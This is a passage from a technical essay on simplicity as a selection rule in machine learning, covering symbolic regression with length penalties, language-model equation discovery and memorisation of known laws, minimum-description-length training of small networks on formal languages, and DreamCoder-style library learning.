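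Lipton had a more modest defense, which Myrvold largely accepts. People are bad at estimating how probable the evidence would be under each theory, and they find it easier to judge how well a theory would explain it. Explanatory virtues can then serve as a quick substitute for a calculation nobody can carry out. Myrvold adds that people should correct the quick judgement when it disagrees with the probabilities and the answer matters. A language model can't do the full calculation either, so the defense might extend to it. But somebody would still have to make the corrections, and rewarding a model for explanatory virtues gives it no incentive to make them itself.

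## Equation discovery that trades accuracy against length

Programs that search for equations have long penalized length. They are a useful test of simplicity as a selection rule because researchers often know the true equation and can check whether the rule picked it. Most of these programs use the penalty to choose which formulas to keep, rather than to update a neural network's parameters.

### How the search works

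Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits data without fixing the formula's form beforehand. In ordinary regression, a scientist chooses the form, such as a straight line, and the computer finds the numbers. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, explains that symbolic regression also searches over the operators and their order. This is much harder because a plus sign can't be changed gradually into a cosine, the way 2.1 can be changed into 2.2.

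The most common method imitates natural selection. The program stores each formula as a tree. For x² + cos y, the plus sign is at the top, with x × x on one branch and the cosine of y on the other. The program starts with random formulas, measures how well each one fits the data, and discards the worst. It then makes new formulas by mutation, which changes a symbol or a branch, and by crossover, which swaps branches between two formulas. After many rounds, it reports the best ones. Complexity is usually measured by counting the nodes in the tree, including every operator, variable and constant, so x² + cos y has a complexity of six.

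Accuracy alone is a poor guide, since a polynomial with enough terms passes through any set of points. Most programs therefore keep the most accurate formula found at each complexity. Together these make up the Pareto front, the formulas that no other formula beats on both accuracy and length. PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, the front page of the manual for a widely used open-source program, gives a small example. The data are 100 points calculated from y = 2.5382 cos x₃ + x₀² − 0.5, along with three input variables that have no effect. PySR printed this front (constants rounded):

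| Formula | Complexity | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.43 | 1 | 42.35 | 0 |
| x₀² | 3 | 3.44 | 1.26 |
| x₀² − 0.28 | 5 | 3.36 | 0.01 |
| x₀² + cos x₃ | 6 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| x₀² + 2.46 cos x₃ | 8 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| x₀² + 2.54 (cos x₃ − 0.20) | 10 | 0.00 | infinite |

The score is the drop in the natural logarithm of the error since the previous row, divided by the number of nodes added. Between the first two rows, the error falls by a factor of 12.3, whose logarithm is 2.51, and the formula grows by two nodes, so the score is 1.26. By default, PySR picks the highest-scoring formula among those whose error is within 1.5 times the lowest. Here it picks the last row, which is the true law once you multiply out the bracket.

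Measurement noise can change which formula PySR chooses. If noise added 1 to every error in the table, the last two formulas would both come within the limit, and PySR would choose the eight-node formula because it would score 0.32 against the other's 0.11. That formula omits the −0.5, which is part of the true law. Selecting by score alone, without the limit, would yield x₀² and lose the cosine as well.

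Desmond objects that such rules have no rigorous justification but can radically change the result. He prefers minimum description length, which measures error and complexity in the same unit. Akaike's score would not be enough here because, as *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) points out, it gives the same penalty to two formulas with the same number of parameters, however many operators each contains.

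### Bloat and parsimony pressure

Formulas in a genetic search also tend to grow. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes a definition of this "bloat" as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". For example, x₀² + x₁ − x₁ has seven nodes but fits no better than x₀², which has three. Bloated formulas take longer to evaluate, are hard to read and can make the search less effective. According to *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026), longer formulas also enlarge the set of hypotheses under consideration, which may increase the risk of fitting noise. The Occam bound likewise depends on the number of hypotheses.

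The standard remedy is parsimony pressure, a preference for smaller formulas during the search. A mild version uses size only to break ties between equally accurate formulas. A stronger version minimizes error + λ × complexity, so the result depends on λ. On PySR's front, the true law minimizes this sum for any λ below 0.12. Between 0.12 and 0.56, the selected formula lacks the constant, and between 0.56 and 0.69 it also has the wrong coefficient on the cosine. Above 0.69 it has no cosine, and above about 19.5 it is just the number 4.43.

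These thresholds apply only to this data set. If y were a length, recording it in millimeters instead of centimeters would multiply every error, and so every threshold, by 100. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) therefore stresses the choice of coefficient. It reports that a constant coefficient only partly controls average formula size, while one that the program adjusts during the run controls it tightly.

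Strong pressure toward short formulas can also harm the search itself. A genetic search builds long formulas by recombining shorter ones that are partly right, and a population reduced to one-node and three-node formulas has little left to recombine. Treating size and error as separate objectives avoids this, but someone must then choose a formula from the resulting Pareto front.

### Newton's law from the solar system

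Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, tried to recover the law of gravitation from NASA data on the orbits of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons (31 bodies in all), at 30-minute intervals from 1980 to 2013. Searching for a formula directly would have taken far too long, so they first trained a neural network on 30 years of the data to predict each body's acceleration. Part of the network calculated the force between each pair of bodies, and each body had one adjustable number that served as its mass. PySR then searched for a formula that reproduced the network's forces on 500 examples.

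They built a good deal of physics into the network. It added up the forces on a body and divided by its mass, as Newton's second law requires, and it made the forces between two bodies equal and opposite, as the third law requires. They also assumed the law is the same everywhere in space and in every direction, and they gave the network distances on a logarithmic scale. PySR could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and received the distance between the two bodies as an input.

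That input mattered more than it may seem. In the coordinates PySR used, Newton's law is

F = −G M₁ M₂ **r** / r³,

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and r is its length. Calculating r from the coordinates takes a square root, which the four operators cannot produce. Without the ready-made distance, the exact law would not have been among the formulas PySR could write.

PySR tested more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the highest score had the form of Newton's law of gravitation. The masses fitted with the original network were off by 9.1 per cent on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error fell to 1.6 per cent. The predicted orbits were then as accurate as those from Newtonian gravity with the correct masses.

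Even before this refitting, the formula predicted the orbits better than the network it was fitted to. Lemos and colleagues attribute this to the search's strong bias toward simplicity. Presumably the network had learned Newton's law plus some errors that no short formula could reproduce. A search for accuracy alone would have favored longer formulas that reproduced them. The penalty on length also favored Newton's law, which takes 13 nodes for each component of the force, over a 17-node candidate that predicted the same orbits.

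So the length penalty helped pick the law from a space that the designers had already narrowed by building in much of Newtonian mechanics. How much it helped is hard to judge without a matching search that ignored length. Lemos and colleagues say the discovery was possible only because of the built-in assumptions. They also think the scoring rule needs more study and advise scientists to treat the top formulas as candidates for further experiments.

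### Whether the true law is the shortest that fits

In both of these examples, the true law was the shortest candidate that fitted almost perfectly. Desmond reports a third case, using a method that generates every formula up to a given complexity. The data were 100,000 noise-free points from a bell curve. The shortest exact formula had seven nodes, and its two fitted constants, 0.3989 and 0.6065, were very close to the true values of 1/√(2π) and 1/√e. Five other leading programs, including PySR, missed this formula, though one of them, Operon, found a longer version of the bell curve with 11 nodes.

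A preference for short formulas therefore helps little if the search never reaches the right one. Exhaustive search solves this problem only for small formulas, because searching up to complexity 10 takes about 200 processor-hours and the time grows exponentially with complexity.

Real data are harder to interpret. Desmond applied exhaustive search and description length to the expansion of the universe, gravity in galaxies, and inflation, the early period of rapid expansion. In each case he found many formulas that did better than the standard ones. Some of these may be better laws. But a standard formula may be true and still lose on one data set, because description length doesn't measure how well it fits into a theory that explains other observations. A penalty on length measures parsimony, so a scientist who also values unification has to add a separate measure of it.

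### Language models that propose equations

Recent systems use language models to suggest formulas. In LLM-SR, the model writes an equation as a short program with the constants left blank. Ordinary software fits the constants, and LLM-SR gives the model the most successful attempts before it proposes more. LaSR uses a model to describe in words what successful formulas have in common, then uses these descriptions to guide PySR's search. Neither system trains the language model.

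A model that has read physics textbooks may remember an equation instead of discovering it. Researchers often test these systems on about 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, where variable names such as "mass" and "distance" can reveal the formula. *LLM-ACES* (2026) recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations exactly and treated this as a sign of recall. For a fairer test, it replaced the variable names in two other collections with neutral labels.

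Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, changed the equations instead. For 111 of their 239 problems, they rearranged a Feynman equation to solve for a different variable, so a formula for the force between two masses might become one for the distance between them. They kept the new equations within the original range of complexity and removed any that a model could write down without data. The other 128 problems add an invented term to a known law. A reaction rate might include the term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration.

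The best system, LLM-SR with the small model GPT-4o-mini, found the right form for 31.5 per cent of the rearranged equations. Without any data, the best model found it for 7.2 per cent. At equal complexity, systems did considerably better on the original Feynman equations than on the rearranged ones, so familiarity made a large difference that length can't explain. *A-SR* (2026) notes that rearranged equations can keep recognizable pieces of the originals, so rearranging them doesn't fully rule out recall.

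Good fits were much more common than correct equations. On the invented problems in materials science, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini fitted 88 per cent to within 10 per cent and found the right form for 20 per cent. LaSR, which inherits PySR's length penalty, fitted fewer (72 per cent) but found the right form more often (28 per cent). This doesn't show that the length penalty helped. On the rearranged equations, LaSR with the same model found the right form for only 6 per cent, far fewer than LLM-SR, and the two systems differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

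Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, asked whether solving the invented problems requires a language model. They wrote a simple program that has no information about what the variables mean. For each problem, it has a fixed library of 10 to 60 terms, such as powers, sines, exponentials, logarithms and products of variables. It starts with the plain variables and repeatedly adds the term that reduces the error most. It stops when the error barely improves or after five additions, a cap that is a crude form of parsimony.

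| Method | Fits within 1 per cent | Right form |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| LLM-SR | 41.1% | 5.4% |
| SR-Scientist, a language-model agent | 63.6% | 7.8% |
| Fixed library | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Terms from a language model | 49.8% | 8.1% |
| Fixed library and language model's terms | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Powers and products only | 27.5% | 1.6% |
| Powers, products and language model's terms | 58.1% | 10.1% |

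The figures for PySR, LLM-SR and SR-Scientist are the best that others had published, under different search budgets. The other rows share one search procedure, so comparing them gives clearer evidence that the language model added almost nothing to the full library. Over four runs, the language model's terms alone solved 257 cases to within 1 per cent, and the library had already solved 254 of them. Although the invented equations were new, they were made of familiar functions that a mechanical search could combine.

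The fixed library also fitted at least 58 per cent of the problems without finding the right form. This gap is partly due to strict grading, since Yao and colleagues counted a form as right only if a judge model rated it correct all ten times. But *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), which used GPT-5 as the judge on LLM-SRBench, also reports single-digit percentages of correct forms.

Newer models do better on a harder test. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on 118 problems from current research. The researchers measured recall by asking each model for the published formula from a description of the variables alone. There were 11 formulas that every model could recall and 46 that none could. In one part of the test, the researchers hid an altered version of each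 published formula in a simulator, and the models had to find it by choosing experiments.

The models found at least the published form 92 per cent of the time for formulas that every model could recall, and 61 per cent of the time for formulas that none could. But on average they found the complete altered law only 12 to 13 per cent of the time, whether or not they knew the original. GPT-6 did far better, at 42 per cent, and it reached 39 per cent on the formulas that no model could recall, which is good evidence that it was discovering laws and not just relying on recall.

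In the other part of the test, which used real data, the judges scored fit and scientific validity separately. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more valid only 53.6 per cent of the time, counting ties in validity as half. One model's best-fitting formula in nuclear physics included a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Huang and colleagues also gave a validity score of zero to any submission whose complexity was hidden in a lookup table or too many fitted constants. Up to 9 per cent of a model's submissions failed this check, so a designer who rewards short formulas would need a similar one.

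Models often failed to choose the best formula they had. When GPT-5.4-mini picked from five of its own finished answers, 60 per cent of the time another candidate beat its pick on fit or validity and at least matched it on the other. A better selection rule could therefore improve results without better candidates, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether a length penalty would do so. Their benchmark would also favor such a penalty somewhat, because they chose the hidden laws partly for simplicity, so success on it can't show that laws of nature tend to be short.

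### Which functions count as basic

The choice of basic functions changes a formula's length. Desmond gives the example of tan x, which takes two nodes if the tangent is available and five if the program has to write sin x / cos x. His code uses k log₂ n bits for the structure of a formula with k nodes and n different symbols. The short version therefore takes 2 bits and the long one 10, a 256-fold difference in prior probability. PySR lets users choose how much each function adds to a formula's complexity, for instance by counting an exponential as three nodes.

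Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, provides an extreme case. He showed that one operation, eml(x, y) = eˣ − ln y, together with the number 1, can produce every function on a scientific calculator. The exponential eˣ is eml(x, 1), which has three nodes. The logarithm takes seven:

ln x = eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)).

The innermost step gives e − ln x, the next raises e to that power, and the last subtracts the logarithm of the result from e, leaving ln x. In ordinary notation eˣ and ln x are equally long, but in this three-symbol language, Desmond's count makes the logarithm 81 times less probable than the exponential before any data are considered. Sines and cosines are also awkward because they require complex numbers in the intermediate steps.

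The objection is correct about length, but enough accurate data will usually outweigh a factor of 81 or 256 when we rank formulas. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023) treats the choice of functions as a prior and suggests comparing the fronts that different sets of functions produce. A formula that does well on all of these fronts depends less on any one choice of functions.

The choice matters more for what a search can find. When Yao and colleagues cut the library down to powers and products, good fits fell from 77.7 to 27.5 per cent and correct forms from 19.8 to 1.6 per cent. A polynomial can approximate an exponential, but the smaller library often could not express the true equation. A universal language does not solve the problem in practice either. Odrzywołek recovered exact formulas from data only when they had at most four levels of nesting, and a follow-up, *Diversity of EML-type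 operators* (2026), describes the recovery rates so far as very limited.

Physicists' usual functions work well partly because they have a good record in earlier laws, which was Goodman's reason for preferring "green" to "grue". LLM-SRBench gives them a further advantage because its invented terms are mostly built from the same functions. Yao and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks withhold whole families of functions from the systems they test. A system would then have to find a suitable basic function before finding a short formula.

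## Neural networks trained to be short descriptions

A neural network has no obvious length, unlike an equation. It is a set of simple units joined by connections, and each connection multiplies the signal passing through it by a number, its weight. Designers usually try to keep a network simple through regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. L1 regularization adds up the sizes of the weights, and L2 adds up their squares. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla, Roni Katzir and colleagues argue that small weights are the wrong kind of simplicity. They write the whole network out in bits and train it to keep that description short.

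### Counting the bits

The test problems are formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. The simplest, aⁿbⁿ, contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives probabilities for the next symbol. While it is reading a's, it can only guess when they will stop. After the first b, the rule determines the rest of the string, because there must be as many b's as a's. To predict where strings of any length end, the network has to count the a's and b's.

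*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with a code that lists the number of units and then, for each unit, the function it applies to its input, any constant it adds, and its outgoing connections with their weights. Each weight is a fraction, encoded as a sign, a numerator and a denominator. The sign takes one bit, and a whole number with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits because the code must also specify the number's length. The weight 2/5 therefore takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits.

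*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights 0.1 and 0.02234 to show how penalizing description length differs from L1 and L2 regularization. Encoding 0.1 as 1/10 takes 13 bits, while encoding 0.02234 as 1,117/50,000 takes 57. L1 and L2 both penalize 0.02234 less because it is smaller.

The MDL objective is the number of bits needed to encode the network plus the number needed to encode the training data given the network. Each symbol in the data takes −log₂ of the probability that the network assigned to it. The total over all symbols is the usual training loss for a language model, so in practice MDL replaces the L1 or L2 penalty with a count of bits. Because both terms are in bits, nobody has to choose a λ to weight the penalty.

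### Why the objective needs a search

Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires a loss that changes smoothly, but the bit count jumps. A weight of 1/2 takes 9 bits, while the nearly equal 501/1,000 takes 41. The number of units can't change gradually either.

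Lan and colleagues therefore used a genetic search like the ones for equations. It evolved 125,000 networks in 250 separate populations over 25,000 generations, adding and removing units and connections and changing weights. Given 500 strings, none with more than 22 a's, it found a network for aⁿbⁿ whose single hidden unit adds one for each a and subtracts one for each b. The network is small enough to trace by hand, and the researchers proved that it works for every n.

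The best conventional network got 99.8 per cent of the predictable symbols right on longer strings. Those strings had up to 1,023 a's, so a network that predicted every b correctly but missed the end of every string would also score 99.8 per cent.

They then ran the same search on aⁿbⁿ with other objectives. The lowest possible expected test loss was 0.258 bits per symbol.

| What the search minimized | Hidden units | Connections | Test loss (bits per symbol) |
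|---|---|---|---|
| Network bits only | 0 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Data bits only | 126 | 299 | infinite |
| Data bits + L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.553 |
| Data bits + L2 | 6 | 33 | infinite |
| Data bits + network bits (MDL) | 1 | 7 | 0.258 |

An infinite loss means that the network gave zero probability to a symbol that occurred. In the first row, the search removed the whole network, leaving only an even guess among three symbols. This is the same over-optimization that made the bare list of seeds score best when each bit of the rule counted four times.

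The search didn't always succeed. In Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested parentheses and square brackets, the network has to keep track of the type of the last unclosed bracket. Lan and colleagues built a network by hand that does this, with a total description length of 147,804 bits. The best network their search found came to 148,497 bits. The correct network therefore scored 693 bits better on the objective, but the search didn't find it.

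### Starting from a perfect solution

When training fails, the cause may be the objective or the search. In his thesis, *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Abudy (2025) explains that one can tell which by starting from a perfect network and checking whether training keeps it. With a good objective, training should replace that network only with one that is at least as good.

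Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, had already compared the objectives on a perfect network and on networks close to it. They hand-built an LSTM, a common type of network with a memory, that handles aⁿbⁿ perfectly, and trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations. The best trained network got 77.3 per cent of the predictable symbols right and first failed at n = 73, but on the training data it matched the hand-built network to three digits.

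The hand-built network needs weights of 127 or more to hold its memory gates fully open or shut. Under L2, a weight of 127 adds 16,129 to the penalty before scaling by λ, but it takes only 19 bits in the fraction code. Since the hand-built network and the flawed one fit the training data equally well, even a very weak L1 or L2 penalty gives the flawed one a better score, while under MDL the hand-built network, which is perfect, scores better by about 2,000 bits.

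Abudy and colleagues extended the test to six languages. They started with a perfect network and trained it further under each objective. In the main experiment, they used a genetic search that could change both the weights and the structure. In the runs without regularization, they capped the network's length in bits to stop it from growing indefinitely. The table gives the gap between each final network's test loss and the lowest possible loss.

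| Language | Bits at start | Bits after MDL | MDL | L1 | L2 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Parentheses | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Parentheses and brackets | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

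A gap can be slightly negative because the test set is finite. MDL came closest to the optimum on every language. The L1 networks gave zero probability to a possible symbol in five of the six languages, and the L2 networks did so in all six. Abudy and colleagues replaced those zeros with 10⁻¹⁰ to avoid infinite losses, so the exact size of many gaps depends on that value.

MDL kept the first three networks at the same length, but earlier MDL searches had produced all three, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. People had built the other three by hand without making them as short as possible, and MDL cut each roughly in half. For parentheses and brackets, the new network was 252 bits shorter but needed about 9 more bits to describe the training data. Its MDL total was therefore lower, although the network was no longer perfect. The toy English network failed more clearly, since it gave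 zero probability to something the grammar allows. With more training data, such errors would add more bits to the total, so MDL would be more likely to avoid them.

When the search could change only the weights, MDL came within 0.8 per cent of the optimum on every language. All four objectives came within 0.2 per cent on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, but on toy English the gap from the optimum was 12.7 per cent with L1, 39.3 per cent with L2 and 38.4 per cent without regularization.

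Gradient descent also moved away from the perfect networks on the three languages where Abudy and colleagues could use it. On the parentheses language, the gap grew from 0.8 per cent to 1.0 without regularization, 4.4 with L2 and 5.0 with L1, so either penalty was worse than none. They couldn't include MDL in this comparison because gradient descent can't optimize it.

### Whether small weights are a kind of short description

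The difference is clearest in the aⁿbⁿ network that L1 selected. Its weights add up to 5.46, against 7.00 for the perfect network, so it is simpler by L1's measure. But it takes 460 bits to write down instead of 139. Those extra 321 bits shorten the encoding of the training data by only 34 bits, by fitting chance patterns in the sample. The network therefore scores worse than the perfect one under MDL, even though it scores better on both terms of the L1 objective.

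Abudy gives the extreme example of a network that memorizes *War and Peace* by storing the text in the digits after the decimal point of a single weight. The weight stays below 1, so L1 and L2 regularization barely penalize it, but its description is as long as the book.

Real computers store weights to a limited precision, which rules out this trick. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that, under this condition, the two kinds of simplicity agree up to a logarithmic factor for looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly. If the shortest program that computes a function has length K, the smallest total weight of any looped network computing that function, in suitable units, approaches K / log₂ K as K grows. A fixed-precision weight holds only a few bits, so a network that stores a book must spread it over many nonzero weights, each of which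 adds to the penalty. The logarithm appears because the pattern of nonzero connections can also store information.

The theorem is consistent with the experiments because it covers very long programs and the best network of any size and structure. The LSTM had only three memory cells, and the counting solution that Lan and colleagues built for it needs large weights. Musat also stresses that the link with short programs holds only for the network with the lowest possible loss, which training may not find.

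There is also practical evidence for small weights. Musat points to networks that had fully memorized their training data and later learned to generalize under weight decay, a close relative of L2, without seeing any new examples. So penalizing large weights can push a network toward a general rule. The formal-language results are consistent with this, but they show that the penalty can also push a network away from an exact rule it already has. When the two kinds of simplicity favored different networks in these tests, the one with the shorter description nearly always generalized better.

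### Larger networks and harder problems

All of this evidence comes from tiny networks and from languages that researchers chose because their rules are short. It is weak evidence about a model that must also store thousands of irregular verbs or historical dates, where the best description may be long. The searches in the 2025 experiments used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours to find networks that take a few hundred bits to describe.

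The code also depends on its designers' choices. A unit that passes on its input unchanged adds no extra bits, a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) adds 4 and a step function adds 8. For parentheses and brackets, Lan and colleagues added a function that gives the remainder after dividing by 3, which their hand-built memory needed. As with equations, a designer who adds the right basic function has already solved part of the problem.

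Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a description length that can serve as a training objective for gradient descent in a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Each weight gets a range of likely values instead of an exact one, and a wider range takes fewer bits to describe. Weights also take fewer bits if they cluster around a few shared values. They proved that, as the network's resources grow, the smallest achievable description length comes within a constant of what the shortest program would give, though the constant may be large, as with Solomonoff's prior.

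They tested the objective on parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Data only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

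Random guessing would score about 50 per cent in the last column. The network that generalizes scores far better on the objective, but gradient descent from random weights ended thousands of times further from it in bits. In a smaller test that failed the same way, Shaw and colleagues found that the shared values had merged into a single cluster, which they suggest as one possible cause of the failure.

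In their paper on compression and generalization, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on the complexity of a trained network. Anyone can compute this limit from the training run without writing out the weights. This could make description length measurable in larger networks, but it doesn't train them to have shorter descriptions.

The most successful attempt so far gives each problem its own small network. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a system for solving the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. CompressARC starts each puzzle with an untrained network of 76,000 parameters, which turns random noise into a full set of grids, including the missing answer. Gradient descent minimizes an estimate of the bits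 needed to specify the noise plus the bits needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids. Nothing constrains the missing grid, so the network fills it in based on its compressed version of the puzzle.

CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each and learning from no other puzzles. A standard image network, also trained only on the puzzle it was attempting, solved 0.75 per cent. Large pretrained models had already reached 87.5 per cent on the benchmark, but with far more data.

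How much of the gain comes from description length is less clear. Liao and Gu designed the network so that swapping colors or rotating a puzzle makes no difference by default, and they gave it operations suited to grids. The image network lacked these advantages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The loss also has no term for the network's weights, which Liao and Gu justify by estimating that the noise and the corrections make up most of the total length. CompressARC therefore rewards a short description of the puzzle given the network, but doesn't directly penalize a complex network.

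## Program learners that build a shared set of concepts

CompressARC gave each puzzle its own network, so it could not use what it learned on one puzzle to solve another. Other systems write their explanations as programs and keep a library of pieces that later programs can reuse. A library makes unification measurable, because a piece used in many explanations makes the whole collection shorter.

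### When a shared concept pays for itself

*SkillZip* (2026), a method for shortening the written instructions that AI agents use, treats a shared piece as useful when defining it once and referring to it takes less text than repeating it.

Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force, for example, both multiply a constant by two quantities and divide by the square of a distance. Written out as c × a × b / (r × r), the pattern takes nine symbols, counting operators. If the library stored the pattern as one concept with four blanks, each law would take only five symbols, one for the concept's name and four to fill the blanks.

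Suppose each symbol takes 4 bits, as in a language with 16 symbols. Defining the concept takes 36 bits, and each use saves 16. Two laws save only 32 bits, so the learner leaves the concept out of its library. A third law of the same form, such as the one for the force between magnetic poles, raises the saving to 48 bits, so the learner adds the concept.

The new name also makes every other formula slightly longer, because a language with 17 symbols needs about 4.09 bits per symbol. If three laws use the concept and the rest of the collection has more than about 120 symbols, the added length cancels the gain. A code that gives common symbols shorter names would reduce the added length.

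Myrvold's measure of unification is how much you can learn about one fact from another if the theory is true. A shared library instead measures the form that explanations have in common. Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law have the same form, so a library saves bits by storing it once. That saving is not evidence of a common cause, since gravity and electricity are different forces.

*Recursive Concept Evolution for Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test inside a language model. A new concept enters the library only if it lowers the loss by more than λ times the penalty assigned to it, so the result again depends on the weight λ, which someone has to choose.

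Finding the best concept is hard even when the rule for choosing it is clear. A more detailed concept shortens a program more each time it is used, but it fits fewer programs. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, proved that choosing the single best concept is NP-complete even if every program is a flat list of symbols. No known method solves all large problems of that kind quickly, so practical systems use shortcuts.

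### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) builds a learning system around this rule. In a typical task, the system gets a few examples, such as lists of numbers before and after sorting, and has to find a program that turns each input into its output. The system starts with a small library of basic functions and repeats a cycle of three phases.

In the "wake" phase, the system searches for programs that solve the tasks. It favors programs that are short when written using the current library and keeps up to five of the best solutions to each task.

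In the "abstraction" phase, it looks for parts that these programs have in common, and chooses new library functions to minimize

bits for the library + bits for all the programs, rewritten to use the library.

The rewriting is necessary because two programs can share an idea without sharing any text. In one example, the system had found a program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. There were about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite them within the limits Ellis and colleagues set. Some of these rewritings expose a common part, which programmers call "map", that applies a given function to every item in a list. Adding map to the library makes both programs shorter. Ellis and colleagues devised a compact way to store all the rewritings, so the system can process them in minutes.

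In the "dreaming" phase, the system trains a neural network to guess which functions a new task will need. Half of the training examples are tasks it has already solved. For the other half, it assembles random programs from the library, runs them to produce imaginary tasks, and solves those. The imaginary tasks give the network enough to learn from, since there are usually only 100 to 200 real tasks. As the library improves, the imaginary tasks become more like real ones.

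A good library also makes the search easier, which can matter more than the bits it saves. Ellis and colleagues point out that the difficulty of the search grows roughly as the number of likely functions raised to the power of the program's length. A language with 16 symbols has about 69 billion strings of nine symbols, while a language with 17 has only 1.4 million strings of five. The inverse-square concept would therefore shrink the search almost 50,000-fold, even with only two laws, where adding it didn't reduce the total number of bits. In DreamCoder, a program for sorting a list took 32 function calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would have taken more than 10⁷² years. With the learned library, the program took five calls, and the system found it in under ten minutes.

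The physics test gave the system numerical examples of 60 laws and mathematical identities from revision sheets for school and medical-college exams. The starting library had arithmetic and some general functions for handling lists, but no vectors or forces. After eight cycles the system had learned 93 per cent of the formulas. It first built functions for vector sums, lengths and inner products, and then a general inverse-square pattern, which it used to find both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law.

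DreamCoder wasn't trained on textbooks, so it couldn't have recalled these formulas as a language model might. But the laws on exam sheets use the same few ideas, which suits a system that looks for shared parts.

Better evidence that the shared concepts helped comes from six other domains, where Ellis and colleagues removed either the abstraction phase or the dreaming phase and tested the system on held-out tasks. The full system solved the most tasks in every domain. In drawing pictures and building towers of blocks it solved nearly all of them, while no reduced version or rival method solved more than 60 per cent. Versions that added each whole solution to the library without looking for common parts also did worse than the full system, so the gain didn't come merely from storing more. Systems with deeper libraries, in which concepts build on other concepts, tended to solve more tasks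 (a correlation of 0.79). The correlation with library size was weaker.

In effect, DreamCoder learns the language in which it measures simplicity. In equation search, the designers chose the basic functions, and their choice had a large effect. DreamCoder instead selects concepts by their record in earlier explanations, much as Goodman's answer to the problem of grue favors "green" for its record of past use. The starting language can be very small. Given only recursion and a few operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, the system rebuilt map and other standard functions while solving 20 beginners' exercises, although this took about five days on 64 processors. The choice of tasks still matters, since a concept that only one task needs will rarely simplify the solution enough to offset the complexity it adds to the language.

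### Whether language models reuse what they store

In many later systems, a language model writes the solutions and stores parts of them for reuse. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas, small proved statements that can help prove larger ones. TroVE stores Python functions for answering mathematics questions. The developers of both systems reported gains in accuracy. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked how often each system used the same stored item more than once.

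LEGO-Prover had stored over 20,000 lemmas, and the model was given 1,233 of them when it wrote its successful proofs. Only one appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in three. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also searched for lemma names alone, to allow for small changes in the text, and found only six cases of reuse. TroVE had 15 functions of its own after answering 3,201 questions. It reused a test for prime numbers in two correct solutions and a test for perfect squares in one.

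They then prevented reuse altogether. On 12 problems, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer when each problem had its own library. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four areas of mathematics they tried. These tests are small, but the results are consistent with the records.

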